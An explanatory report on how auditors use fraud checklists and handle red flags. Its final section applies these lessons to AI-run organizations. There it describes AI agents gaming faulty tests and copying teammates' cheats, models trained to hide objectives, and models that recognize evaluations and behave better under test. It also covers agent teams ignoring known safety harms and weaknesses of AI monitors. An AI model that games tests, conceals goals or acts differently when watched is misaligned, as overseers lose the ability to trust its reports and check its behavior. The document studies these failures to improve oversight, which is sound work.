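According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), auditors must also document, among other things, the key elements of their understanding, its sources and their risk assessment procedures. An auditor who has thought hard about how managers might cheat will probably describe several possible frauds in the file. If one of them turns out to be real, an investor's lawyer can ask why the auditor anticipated the fraud but failed to detect it.

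There is some evidence for this worry. Eutsler, Nickell and Robb (2016) cite an experiment by Reffett in which documenting awareness of a fraud risk made auditors more likely to face litigation after a fraud. In SEC enforcement cases over frauds between 1995 and 2012, they found that the SEC was more likely to act against auditors who had warned, in their report on the last false accounts, that the company might not survive. They suggest that regulators may penalize auditors for recording that they knew of a risk factor. Alternatively, the companies with such warnings may have been the ones that collapsed, causing larger losses and putting more pressure on the SEC to act.

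An auditor who skips a routine check on A to make time for B, and then misses an ordinary fraud in A, will have trouble defending the departure from the firm's program. Adding a test is safer than replacing one, which is another reason strategic planning tends to increase the cost of the audit.

Inspectors can push auditors further toward the predictable accounts. The American Accounting Association summarizes an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for accounts they thought regulators would inspect, and fewer for others with a higher risk of misstatement. They planned about seven more hours for customers' unpaid bills when the risk of inspection was high, although the risk of misstatement was the same.

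Auditors in that experiment treated inspectors much as a dishonest manager treats auditors. The PCAOB has adopted part of the same remedy. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), the PCAOB planned to select more audits at random and to look more often at areas it had seldom examined, partly to make inspections less predictable.

Evidence from real audits is thin. Brazel and colleagues' survey, which NC State (2010) describes, linked good brainstorming to surprise inventory checks but did not test strategic reasoning. A direct test would assign strategic reasoning to some audits at random and count the frauds that auditors found in each group. Suppose that 2% of clients commit fraud and that strategic reasoning raises the share auditors detect from 30% to 50%. A study would need about 93 frauds in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that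 difference, which means more than 9,000 audits in total.

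## What happens to red flags on real audits

Regulators inspect the files of finished audits, and their findings are the best evidence of how auditors treat red flags with real clients, deadlines and budgets. The evidence is incomplete because inspectors can't see what an auditor noticed but never wrote down.

Inspectors report that some auditors miss red flags, some note them but don't change their tests, and some fill in the form mechanically. A better checklist could help only with the missed flags.

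### Forms filled in mechanically

In January 2007 the PCAOB (2007) reported on how auditors were carrying out their duties on fraud, based on important or recurring observations from its inspections. The report named no firms and changed no rules. McIntyre (2007), in *PCAOB Report*, quotes a finding that auditors often recorded their thinking about fraud only by ticking off items on a checklist or standard audit program. According to CFO, the inspectors wanted evidence that auditors had performed the procedures they signed for, but didn't find it on a number of audits and suspected that senior staff were not supervising closely enough.

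*PCAOB Details Auditor Duties Regarding Fraud Detection* (Hamilton, 2007) reports that the regulator considered checklists useful for identifying fraud but thought that auditors who applied the standard mechanically were unlikely to detect much. Careful and careless forms look alike to a reviewer. An auditor who ticks "no" beside a question about deals with related parties after looking up the directors' other companies leaves the same mark as one who copies the answer from last year's form.

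Outsiders could not tell how common these failures were because the PCAOB gave no percentages. The D&O Diary's *PCAOB Says Auditors Should Sharpen Fraud Detection* (2007) complained about this, and also that the regulator did not reveal whether any of the criticized audits had missed a fraud that later came to light. Some of the criticized teams may have done the work but failed to record it. For several audits, the inspectors wrote that the team "was unable to demonstrate" that it had held its brainstorming session.

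Audit paperwork can misrepresent the work behind it. The Financial Reporting Council's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) describes a case that the British regulator called highly unusual. A senior manager at the accounting firm BDO created false audit evidence and pasted partners' signatures into 39 audit reports between 2012 and 2019. Two partners admitted that they had little or no involvement in many of the audits they were supposed to lead. In May 2019 a partner found an unauthorized copy of their own signature on a published report, a clear red flag. Nobody investigated the manager then, and the forgeries continued until the firm suspended the manager that December. BDO and the two partners paid £6.1 million after a discount for settling.

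### Flags noted, tests unchanged

Inspectors more often describe a team that identifies a fraud risk, records it properly and then runs the tests it would have run anyway. The 2007 report included this failure, and the best numbers on it come from a review by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) of 32 audits by 13 firms, covering the 2022 and 2023 financial years. For each audit, the AFM examined the work on management override and on at least one fraud risk specific to the client.

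In the AFM's *Insufficient audit procedures in response to fraud risks* (2025), all 32 audit teams had spent time on fraud risks, but in 23 of the audits the auditor had too little evidence on at least one of those risks. Many teams had performed only the standard procedures they would perform on any large balance, whatever its risk. Inspectors found few cases in which auditors had changed the timing of a test.

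In some of the examples, the auditors came close to following up a red flag properly but did not finish the work. One team was worried about bribery and obtained a list of commissions the client had paid to agents, but did not examine the contracts or find out what the agents had done for the money. Another selected payments to countries with a reputation for corruption but did not check some of them against the original documents. A third skipped a payment because it was too small to be material.

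A suspected bribe can matter to an audit even when the payment is small. Suppose a construction company pays an agent a €300,000 commission and its auditor treats anything below €2 million as immaterial. If the commission was a bribe that won a €40 million contract, the accounts may include €40 million of sales that the company could lose, and it could also be fined. The AFM found that auditors assessing corruption risks tended to judge commissions alone and not connect them to the sales they had produced.

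The AFM found this fault in 23 of 32 audits (72%), but the rate across all Dutch audits may differ, because the sample was small and the AFM deliberately chose audits whose published reports mentioned several fraud risks. Inspectors found problems in 6 of 12 audits at firms licensed to audit listed companies, banks and insurers, and in 17 of 20 at other firms. In ten audits, the passage on fraud in the auditor's published report was incorrect or incomplete and made the work sound better than it was.

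PCAOB inspections in the United States have also consistently found audit teams whose tests did not specifically address the fraud risk, including teams that had only asked questions, according to a 2022 statement by SEC accounting staff. PCAOB standards do not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence, and a manager who has invented a customer will also lie about it. The staff also told auditors not to respond to a fraud risk merely by increasing sample sizes, which is how most of the seniors in Hammersley and colleagues' experiment responded.

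Part of the problem is how teams write the risk down. The SEC staff thought that a risk recorded only as "fraudulent revenue recognition" was most likely too broad to design a test for. A risk written as "sales staff may be letting distributors return goods after year end" is specific enough to make the test fairly clear.

### Flags missed

Missed flags are harder to document because the evidence is something the auditors didn't do. The 2007 report mentions transactions that should have made auditors consider fraud, with no sign that they did. It also describes teams that miscalculated the amount that counts as material or kept an incomplete list of the errors they found, so they never properly evaluated some of those errors. This can hide a red flag, because four small errors that all raise profit may suggest that a manager is manipulating the accounts, but auditors will only see the pattern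 if they consider the errors together.

The SEC's enforcement cases are worse because the agency alleged that auditors ignored red flags and contradictory information. In Britain, the FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, published in October 2025, summarizes serious findings at the twelve largest firms. These include reaching conclusions about fraud risk without a robust assessment and inadequately testing journal entries for signs of management override.

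The Dutch regulator, the AFM, found in *Towards improved fraud risk analysis* (2025) that auditors still too often set aside the fraud risk that the standard tells them to presume in revenue, even though firms had tightened their procedures and some required auditors to consult first. The IAASB's 2025 revision of ISA 240 is meant to correct the same weakness.

Auditors can also miss a flag because they compare the client's figures with the wrong benchmark. Brazel, Jones and Lian surveyed 30 auditors about the benchmarks they use to look for unusual figures during planning. They then tested the benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC documented between 1994 and 2014, and on listed companies that had not committed fraud. According to NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the two most popular benchmarks relied entirely on the company's own accounts,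 such as comparing this year's revenue with last year's. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they did not work at all. The best benchmark was the gap between the company's revenue growth and its industry's.

Suppose a furniture maker reports that its revenue rose from $100 million to $101 million in a year when its industry's revenue fell 8%. An auditor who compares the figure only with last year's sees 1% growth and looks no further. An auditor who compares it with the industry sees about $9 million more revenue than the company would have had if it had shrunk along with its competitors. Managers who invent sales can also invent matching costs to keep the profit margin and other ratios within the accounts steady, but they can't control the industry's figures.

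Similarly, some companies in the study committed fraud when revenue fell across their industry, apparently to hide that theirs had fallen too. Comparing revenue with last year's is least likely to catch this kind of fraud, because flat revenue looks normal.

Some companies outgrow their industry honestly, so the gap only justifies further questions. The 429 cases are also all detected frauds. If implausible growth helps attract investigators, the study will overstate how well the industry benchmark works on undetected frauds. Still, industry figures are easy to obtain, and the survey suggests that many auditors don't use them.

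### Whether inspection results are improving

In the US, the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at the four largest firms fell from 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). A deficiency counts as serious when inspectors believe the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Audits may have improved, inspectors may have chosen easier ones, or they may have become more lenient, and the percentages alone don't show which of these happened.

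These figures also cover every part of the audit, and a team can fail on a property valuation without having mishandled any fraud risk. A narrower set of American results, from the PCAOB's 2025 reviews of 103 audits of securities brokers and dealers, is more relevant to fraud. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that deficiency rates fell. Revenue, journal entries and the evaluation of audit results had the most deficiencies, and the standards expect auditors to look hardest for fraud in the first two.

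The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, cautions against reading too much into such figures. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that inspectors choose particular audits and risk areas, so the results may not be representative or comparable from year to year. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Both points are fair, and they apply equally to years with good results.

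British results have been steadier. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspected audits. The FRC rated 79% as good or needing only limited improvements, the same as a year earlier, while the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. This year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between them and the high-risk ones. The firms attributed their failures to teams that had not tailored their risk assessments, often because they relied too much on the previous year's approach, and had paid too little attention to areas they considered routine.

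The Dutch regulator, the AFM, returned to the subject in late 2025 and looked at six firms and 12 audits. It found that auditors were identifying fraud risk factors more often and describing the risks more specifically. Firms had trained staff as in-house fraud experts, and some training put auditors in an escape room where they had to think like a fraudster. But some auditors did not know about their firm's new procedures or did not follow them, and the AFM thought firms had little idea which measures worked.

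All of this progress is in how auditors analyze fraud risk. The earlier review found the tests that follow this analysis inadequate in 23 of 32 audits, and the AFM scheduled a new review of those tests for 2026. The experimental evidence suggests that the tests will be harder to improve than the analysis, since auditors in several experiments recognized a higher risk and still did not choose better tests.

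### Why an auditor lets a flag go

Auditors may miss red flags because they are thinking about something else. Someone matching 60 invoices to 60 shipping documents is concentrating on dates and amounts, and has to remember to consider whether a document looks strange. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention later, while busy with another task, prospective memory. *Remembering Fraud in the Future* (Ashley Austin, 2023) applies the idea to auditors. Prospective memory would help explain how a team can discuss a fraud scheme in a good brainstorming session in September and then miss it in February.

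An auditor who notices a flag has reasons to drop it. Following it up takes time that the budget doesn't include, delays other work, may annoy the client and usually uncovers no fraud. With the illustrative figures used earlier, where 2% of clients commit fraud and a flag doubles the odds, about 24 of every 25 flagged clients are honest. Suppose a junior auditor values a supervisor's praise for finding a fraud at 10, and the overtime and irritation of each fruitless inquiry at −1. Pursuing all 25 flags leaves the junior 14 worse off, even though investors would want every one pursued.

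Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer use "costly skepticism" to mean skepticism that was reasonable at the time but cost money and found nothing. The obvious remedy is to reward it, which they tested in three experiments. NC State describes the experiments in *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*.

In one experiment, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience read a case containing a minor, moderate or severe red flag. Half of them first learned that they had been rewarded for costly skepticism on an earlier job. These auditors were less likely than the others to act on the flag. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the reward had surprised them. As Brazel put it, they felt they had been lucky and "decided to quit while they were ahead".

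A repeat of the experiment tested 36 auditors and 52 accounting graduate students. The auditors reacted as before, but the students who had received a reward became more likely to follow up. Students had not yet learned that skepticism goes unrewarded, so they did not see a reward as a fluke. In the last experiment, with 71 students, half learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and this led to a larger increase in finding and investigating red flags.

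Firms should be cautious about consistent support for skepticism as a remedy, since it worked on students and these experiments didn't test it on experienced auditors. Experienced auditors responded badly to a single reward, so one-off prizes for skepticism look like a bad idea. Consistent support would plausibly work better if they responded badly because the reward surprised them, but a firm might have to keep it up for several years before staff believed it would last.

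In a later study, the same researchers asked which supervisors give such rewards. They had 127 auditors evaluate a junior who had spotted a genuine red flag, investigated it properly, and found an innocent explanation. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* reports that the researchers examined 19 possible influences and found three strongly associated with a good evaluation. Supervisors who rated the junior well tended to suspend judgment until they had the evidence, to have been rewarded for skepticism themselves, and to have worked where juniors and seniors consulted each other freely.

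If none of the 19 mattered, about one would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so three is somewhat more than chance would normally produce. The study also can't show that being rewarded makes someone a better supervisor, because skeptical people may both earn such rewards and give them. According to the paper's abstract, supervisors rewarded their staff when they believed their own partner would approve. A junior's willingness to pursue a flag may therefore depend on a partner two levels up whom the junior rarely meets.

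Douglas Carmichael, the PCAOB's first chief auditor, told CFO in 2007 that he had often seen auditors issue an opinion when they should have known their evidence was insufficient. He blamed lead partners who would not risk the relationship with an important client. The SEC staff also lists pressures such as tight deadlines, fee pressure, budgets, and staff evaluations that unintentionally discourage skepticism.

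### Tests that somebody else built

Auditors increasingly use data analytics, software tests that compare or chart a client's figures to find anything odd. The person who designs a test for a client may move to another job and leave the test to a successor. Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby (2025) examined whether the successor takes the test's warnings as seriously as the designer would.

NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes a study in which researchers gave 173 audit practitioners a case involving such a test. The test showed that a company's sales were largely in line with its other data and with industry trends, except in one place that suggested possible fraud. Some participants took the role of the test's developer. Others had inherited the test, and a third group had inherited it with a detailed memo on how it was developed. The article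 reports the share of participants who wanted more work done.

| Who built the test | Wanted more work |
|---|---|
| The participant | 54% |
| Somebody else | 26% |
| Somebody else, with a memo | 34% |

Every group saw the same red flag, so the difference in follow-up came from how the auditors felt about the test. The analysis suggests that auditors followed up more when they felt the test was their own, which is called psychological ownership. Even among auditors who had built the test, nearly half did not ask for more work.

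The memo takes little effort, and Brazel recommends it, but its effect looks modest. If the three groups were about equal in size, the eight-percentage-point difference on this one measure is roughly five people and could easily have arisen by chance. According to the paper's abstract, the memo did reduce the harm from inheriting a test, but on these figures it closed less than a third of the gap between inheritors and developers.

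The result may also apply to checklists, although the researchers did not test them. Almost nobody who fills in a fraud checklist helped write it. If auditors take inherited warnings less seriously, they would give less weight to a red flag ticked on the firm's standard form than to a suspicion their own team came up with. Landis and colleagues made the same argument about brainstorming when they advised giving the list only to the leader.

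### Who uncovers frauds

External auditors are seldom the first to expose a fraud. In its 2024 report on cases its members had investigated, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external audits first uncovered 3% of the frauds, while tips uncovered 43%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and credited auditors with exposing about 10% and employees about 17%.

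The two figures differ largely because they cover different kinds of cases. Most of the examiners' cases are thefts by staff, many of them too small to materially misstate a large company's accounts, and auditors never agreed to find those. The 10% figure is a fairer measure of how well audits detect fraud, because it covers frauds large enough to matter to investors.

Many frauds are discovered by accident, in ways no audit plan would include. The D&O Diary recounts the case of a lending executive at the American bank KeyCorp who, according to a Cleveland newspaper, was about to plead guilty to embezzling $40 million over nine years. He made up loans to real European banks, kept the money and used new loans to cover the old ones. He had bought homes worth millions and a 12-carat engagement ring, which would count under "changes in behavior or lifestyle" in SAS 99's appendix. A colleague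 caught him because he used one of the European credit lines to pay his credit card bill.

Both percentages understate what audits achieve, because they count only exposed frauds. An audit can also stop a fraud before it starts, or before the company publishes its accounts. For example, if an auditor doubts a large December sale and asks for proof of delivery, the finance director may remove the sale and call it an error. The audit file then records a corrected mistake, and the case never enters a database of frauds.

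The distortion could be large. Suppose that 100 managers would falsify their accounts if nobody audited them. The prospect of an audit deters 40, and another 30 try but back down when the auditor asks questions. The remaining 30 publish false accounts. Auditors later expose two of these frauds, other people expose 18, and ten are never discovered. Auditors get credit for two of the 20 known frauds, or 10%, although audits prevented 70 of the 100 false reports.

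The same example also shows how the official count can overstate auditors' success. Auditors found two of the 30 published frauds, or just under 7%, but including the ten that nobody discovered would lower the rate to 5%. The figure of 70 deterred frauds is a guess. In experiments, managers expected to cheat less when the audit was harder to predict, which suggests that audits do deter fraud. No study has reliably measured how much, so defenders and critics of auditing can each assume the figure that suits them.

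Auditors also depend on information from the client. The FRC's investigation of Carillion, a British construction group that collapsed, found that its 2016 accounts relied on profit forecasts for three contracts that were more than £200 million better than the site staff's forecasts. Two former finance directors had several chances to make sure the auditors got information that would have shown the true position, but failed to do so. The FRC had already penalized the auditor, KPMG, for its own failings on those audits. An auditor who had asked the site staff directly might have heard a different number, which is why SAS 99 told auditors to question people outside the finance department.

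Some auditors have argued that finding more fraud requires a different kind of audit. In November 2006 the heads of the six largest audit firms proposed several ideas, which the PCAOB then scheduled for discussion, according to CFO. Companies could undergo a forensic audit every three or five years, or at random, or shareholders could decide how much fraud detection to pay for. Regular forensic audits would have greatly increased companies' bills, while random ones would have cost less and been harder for a dishonest manager to plan around.

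## What the audit evidence suggests about AI-run organizations

Auditors have used risk checklists for decades and researchers have tested them, and what they have learned may also help with AI-run organizations, where AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions under aims that people set. Companies have begun to give work to teams of these agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email, a code editor or a payment system. At an online dealer in machine parts, for instance, agents might choose suppliers, set prices, answer customers and pay invoices, while two owners set a profit target and sign the accounts.

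No study appears to have tested whether a checklist like the ones auditors use for fraud works on an AI-run organization. Applying the audit findings to these organizations is therefore an argument by analogy, though recent experiments on AI models and agent teams test parts of it.

### Two arrangements that could become checklists

Developers of the most advanced AI models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists 37 possible sources of large-scale risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight or detecting whether somebody is evaluating the model. Ten are propensities, such as "colluding" with other AI systems. The other 13 concern a model's design and setting, such as the tools it can use and how many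 people use it.

The drafters call the list "non-exhaustive", much as the board behind SAS 99 called its risk factors only examples. The process around the list also resembles an audit. A developer identifies the risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The developer also writes scenarios of how the harm from each risk could happen.

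The list would work poorly as a yes-or-no checklist. Nearly every leading model can use tools, process images and work autonomously, so ticking those entries would do little to identify the dangerous ones. If all dangerous models and 95% of safe ones have a capability, finding it in a model multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 1.05.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed an accord with the Trump administration. Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, but in December 2026 the companies accepted dates for parts of it. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external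 auditor*, each company has until December 31, 2026 to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

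Neither arrangement is a checklist yet, but an outside auditor needs something to check against, and minimum standards are easy to turn into a yes-or-no list, as happened with the examples in SAS 82.

### The argument from auditing

The audit findings suggest four reasons to expect trouble from such a form:

1. A list draws attention to what is on it.
2. Recording a risk does not by itself change the tests.
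3. The party under examination may learn the list.
4. Checkers who raise false alarms may pay a price for it.

The findings about learning the checklist and avoiding false alarms come from people with bonuses and careers to protect, and AI agents may have no such motives.

### What a list leads a checker to overlook

Asare and Wright's checklist may have led auditors to underestimate the fraud risk at a fraudulent company because it omitted most signs of that fraud. Researchers can study the same problem in AI by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it.

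*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an early exercise of this kind. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, and to conceal this. Teams of investigators then examined the model without being told its hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

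Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger version with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most had learned not to admit it. The investigator, an AI agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then wrote ten guesses about its planted behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

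Some investigators could also read results from Petri, an automated tool that had put each model through 106 scripted scenarios, many about dramatic sabotage, and saved the 50 most suspicious conversations. These investigators succeeded slightly less often, in 30.9% of runs. The effect varied by behavior, as two examples show.

| Planted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with the inspection results as well |
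|---|---|---|
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the others almost never asked about. The inspection results therefore worked much like a red-flag questionnaire, because they helped investigators find what the inspection had covered but distracted them from the rest.

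Other aids broaden the search instead. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment with 71 human auditors in which AI assistance more than tripled the share of attempts that exposed a failure. Auditors with AI assistance also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5 without it. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study used another model to write varied prompts for the investigator and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The difference seems to be whether the aid supplies conclusions or generates new questions.

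AI checkers also don't tire, unlike an audit team with 40 items to cover in one hour. An organization could run one checker with the list and another without it, then combine their findings. If the two searches were independent, at least one would find the animal-welfare behavior about 97% of the time and the deferential behavior about 74% of the time. The combined list of guesses would be longer, though, and most of them would be wrong.

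The European list has a more basic gap for this purpose, because it covers models rather than the systems that companies build from them. Its drafters do want developers to consider the surrounding system, and one entry mentions interactions with other AI systems. But faults can come from how a team of agents divides its work, and checking one agent may not reveal them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by giving the same job to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

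With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the teams' software caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents' software. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A company could not have predicted these results by checking a single agent or a team on another job.

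### Recording a risk and acting on it

Dutch inspectors often found that audit teams had spent time on a fraud risk without gathering enough evidence about it. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar weakness in agent teams. In one version of the sepsis job, the manager agent wrote a safety requirements document and gave it to every programmer. The document did not make the teams more likely to test the finished software on real data or to notice that it would miss sick patients.

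In another version, the manager put one programmer in charge of safety and let that programmer change any file. The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' records and note whether anyone tested the whole system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's benefit remained after adjusting for those three behaviors.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with a plain team | Gain left after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing |
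|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The lone agent did better mostly because it tested its work and fixed the problems it found. Testing and finding problems explain about seven points of its advantage, and trying to fix them explains about 13 more. The split depends on the order in which the researchers added these factors, but it suggests that much of the teams' shortfall came after they had seen the problem. Agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it resembles the free riding in large brainstorming meetings.

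The document still helped, probably because it made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the software. So writing down the risks can improve the work even when it doesn't improve the tests.

Other remedies were unreliable. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news job than on the sepsis job. All the agents ran on Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

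Sheshadri and colleagues' investigators also failed to use evidence they already had. One planted behavior was writing code that returned the expected answers to impossible programming problems. A tool that shows which concepts are active inside a model pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. Auditors did something similar when they rated fraud risk as high without suspecting any particular scheme. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a stronger one might have made the connection.

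AI-run organizations have a clear advantage because software can keep a complete log of agents' actions, whereas Dutch inspectors had to reconstruct from the files what the auditors did. A program can then check whether each recorded risk led to a new test and keep the item open until it has. Checking whether the new test could find the fault is harder to automate.

Catching a problem may not stop it either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could only fail it or report it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see in the team's shared record that the system had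 accepted a teammate's cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code before it was labeled in the record. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all of them were labeled as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat copied it, because even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the faulty test.

The reviewer also ran on the same model as the workers, and copies of one model may miss the same faults. If three checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model, and three-quarters of their misses are faults the model can't recognize, all three will miss about 15% of faults. Human audit teams have this problem to a lesser degree, because their members have different experience and know different things about the client.

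Vaid's reviewer could spot cheating that its own model often committed as a worker. But these cheats broke an explicit rule, which makes them easier to spot than a fault nobody has described. Srinivasan and colleagues' same-model reviews helped little, but their experiment can't show whether reviewers using a different model would have done better.

### When the agent recognizes the test

A manager who knows that auditors count only the large warehouses can hide false stock in a small one. AI agents may also learn what their examiners look for, because the European list is public and developers train models on large amounts of public text. Leading models can often detect when somebody is applying the list, which makes knowledge of it matter more.

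In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors, so models released since the study can probably tell the difference more reliably.

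An agent may recognize a test when asked without having thought about it during the test or behaved differently because of it. Its log may not be enough to tell which of these happened. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

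*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that searching the logs for a model's remarks about being in a test gives only a minimum count of the times it recognized one. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, so at least some of its good behavior in those tests may have depended on recognizing them.

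Safety checks can understate how often an agent breaks rules if the agent can often tell tests from real tasks. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it identifies both kinds correctly 80% of the time, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows, it will break the rule in 1% of tests and 4% of real tasks. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would measure the 1% more precisely but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 4%.

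Repeated tests can still reveal things that no audit can, because a tester can rerun an agent from the same starting point and change one detail, such as who is asking. An auditor can't do this with a finance director. One behavior that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in models was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. Investigators using ordinary chat rarely found it. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Investigators with that tool noticed this, compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

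Testers can also avoid the problem by examining real work after the agents have finished it. The agents then have no test to recognize, though they may know that somebody checks some of their work.

### The price of a false alarm

Auditors who pursue a red flag and find nothing may lose their supervisors' approval. Even if an AI checker doesn't care about approval, people in the organization can still adjust it to give fewer warnings.

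Suppose the agents at a large company finish 100,000 tasks a day and commit a serious violation in ten of them. A checker that flags 90% of violations and 1% of honest tasks will raise about 1,009 flags, of which nine are genuine. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, a day's flags take 84 hours. The company might then make the checker stricter, so that it flags only 0.05% of honest tasks and the review takes under five hours. But if the stricter checker also flags only half of the violations, the company misses five a day instead of one, even though nobody penalized the checker for raising warnings.

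A second AI model could screen the flags before a person sees them, an inexpensive remedy that few audit teams have. It helps most when the two models make different mistakes.

A system can also penalize honest agents unintentionally. In Vaid's experiments, honest agents followed the instructions and wrote correct code, but the record listed it as rejected because it failed the faulty test. Of the agents who saw six honest teammates fail this way, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

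Warnings from honest agents worked if they arrived early. When a message in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. Timing mattered because the system's acceptance of a cheat seemed to act as permission. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record had not labeled it.

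These results may depend on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was also a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are limited evidence of how often cheating begins in working organizations.

### Designing the checks

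The most useful change would be to measure how many faults the checkers find. Audit researchers have struggled with this because frauds are rare and many stay hidden. An AI-run organization can create test cases by planting faults, such as invoices from suppliers that don't exist or an agent with instructions to skip a safety test. It should mix these with clean cases, because a checker that flags everything would find every planted fault.

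The fewer faults are planted, the less precisely a test measures the detection rate. If checkers find 30 of 50, the true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. Three successes by four teams, as in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a single team examined ten models for deliberate underperformance, and acknowledges that this was too little to estimate a detection rate.

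The planted faults also need to vary in how hard they are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviors with different training methods, and the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An organization that planted only the easy kind would greatly overestimate its checkers. Real faults may be even harder to find, because nobody plants them.

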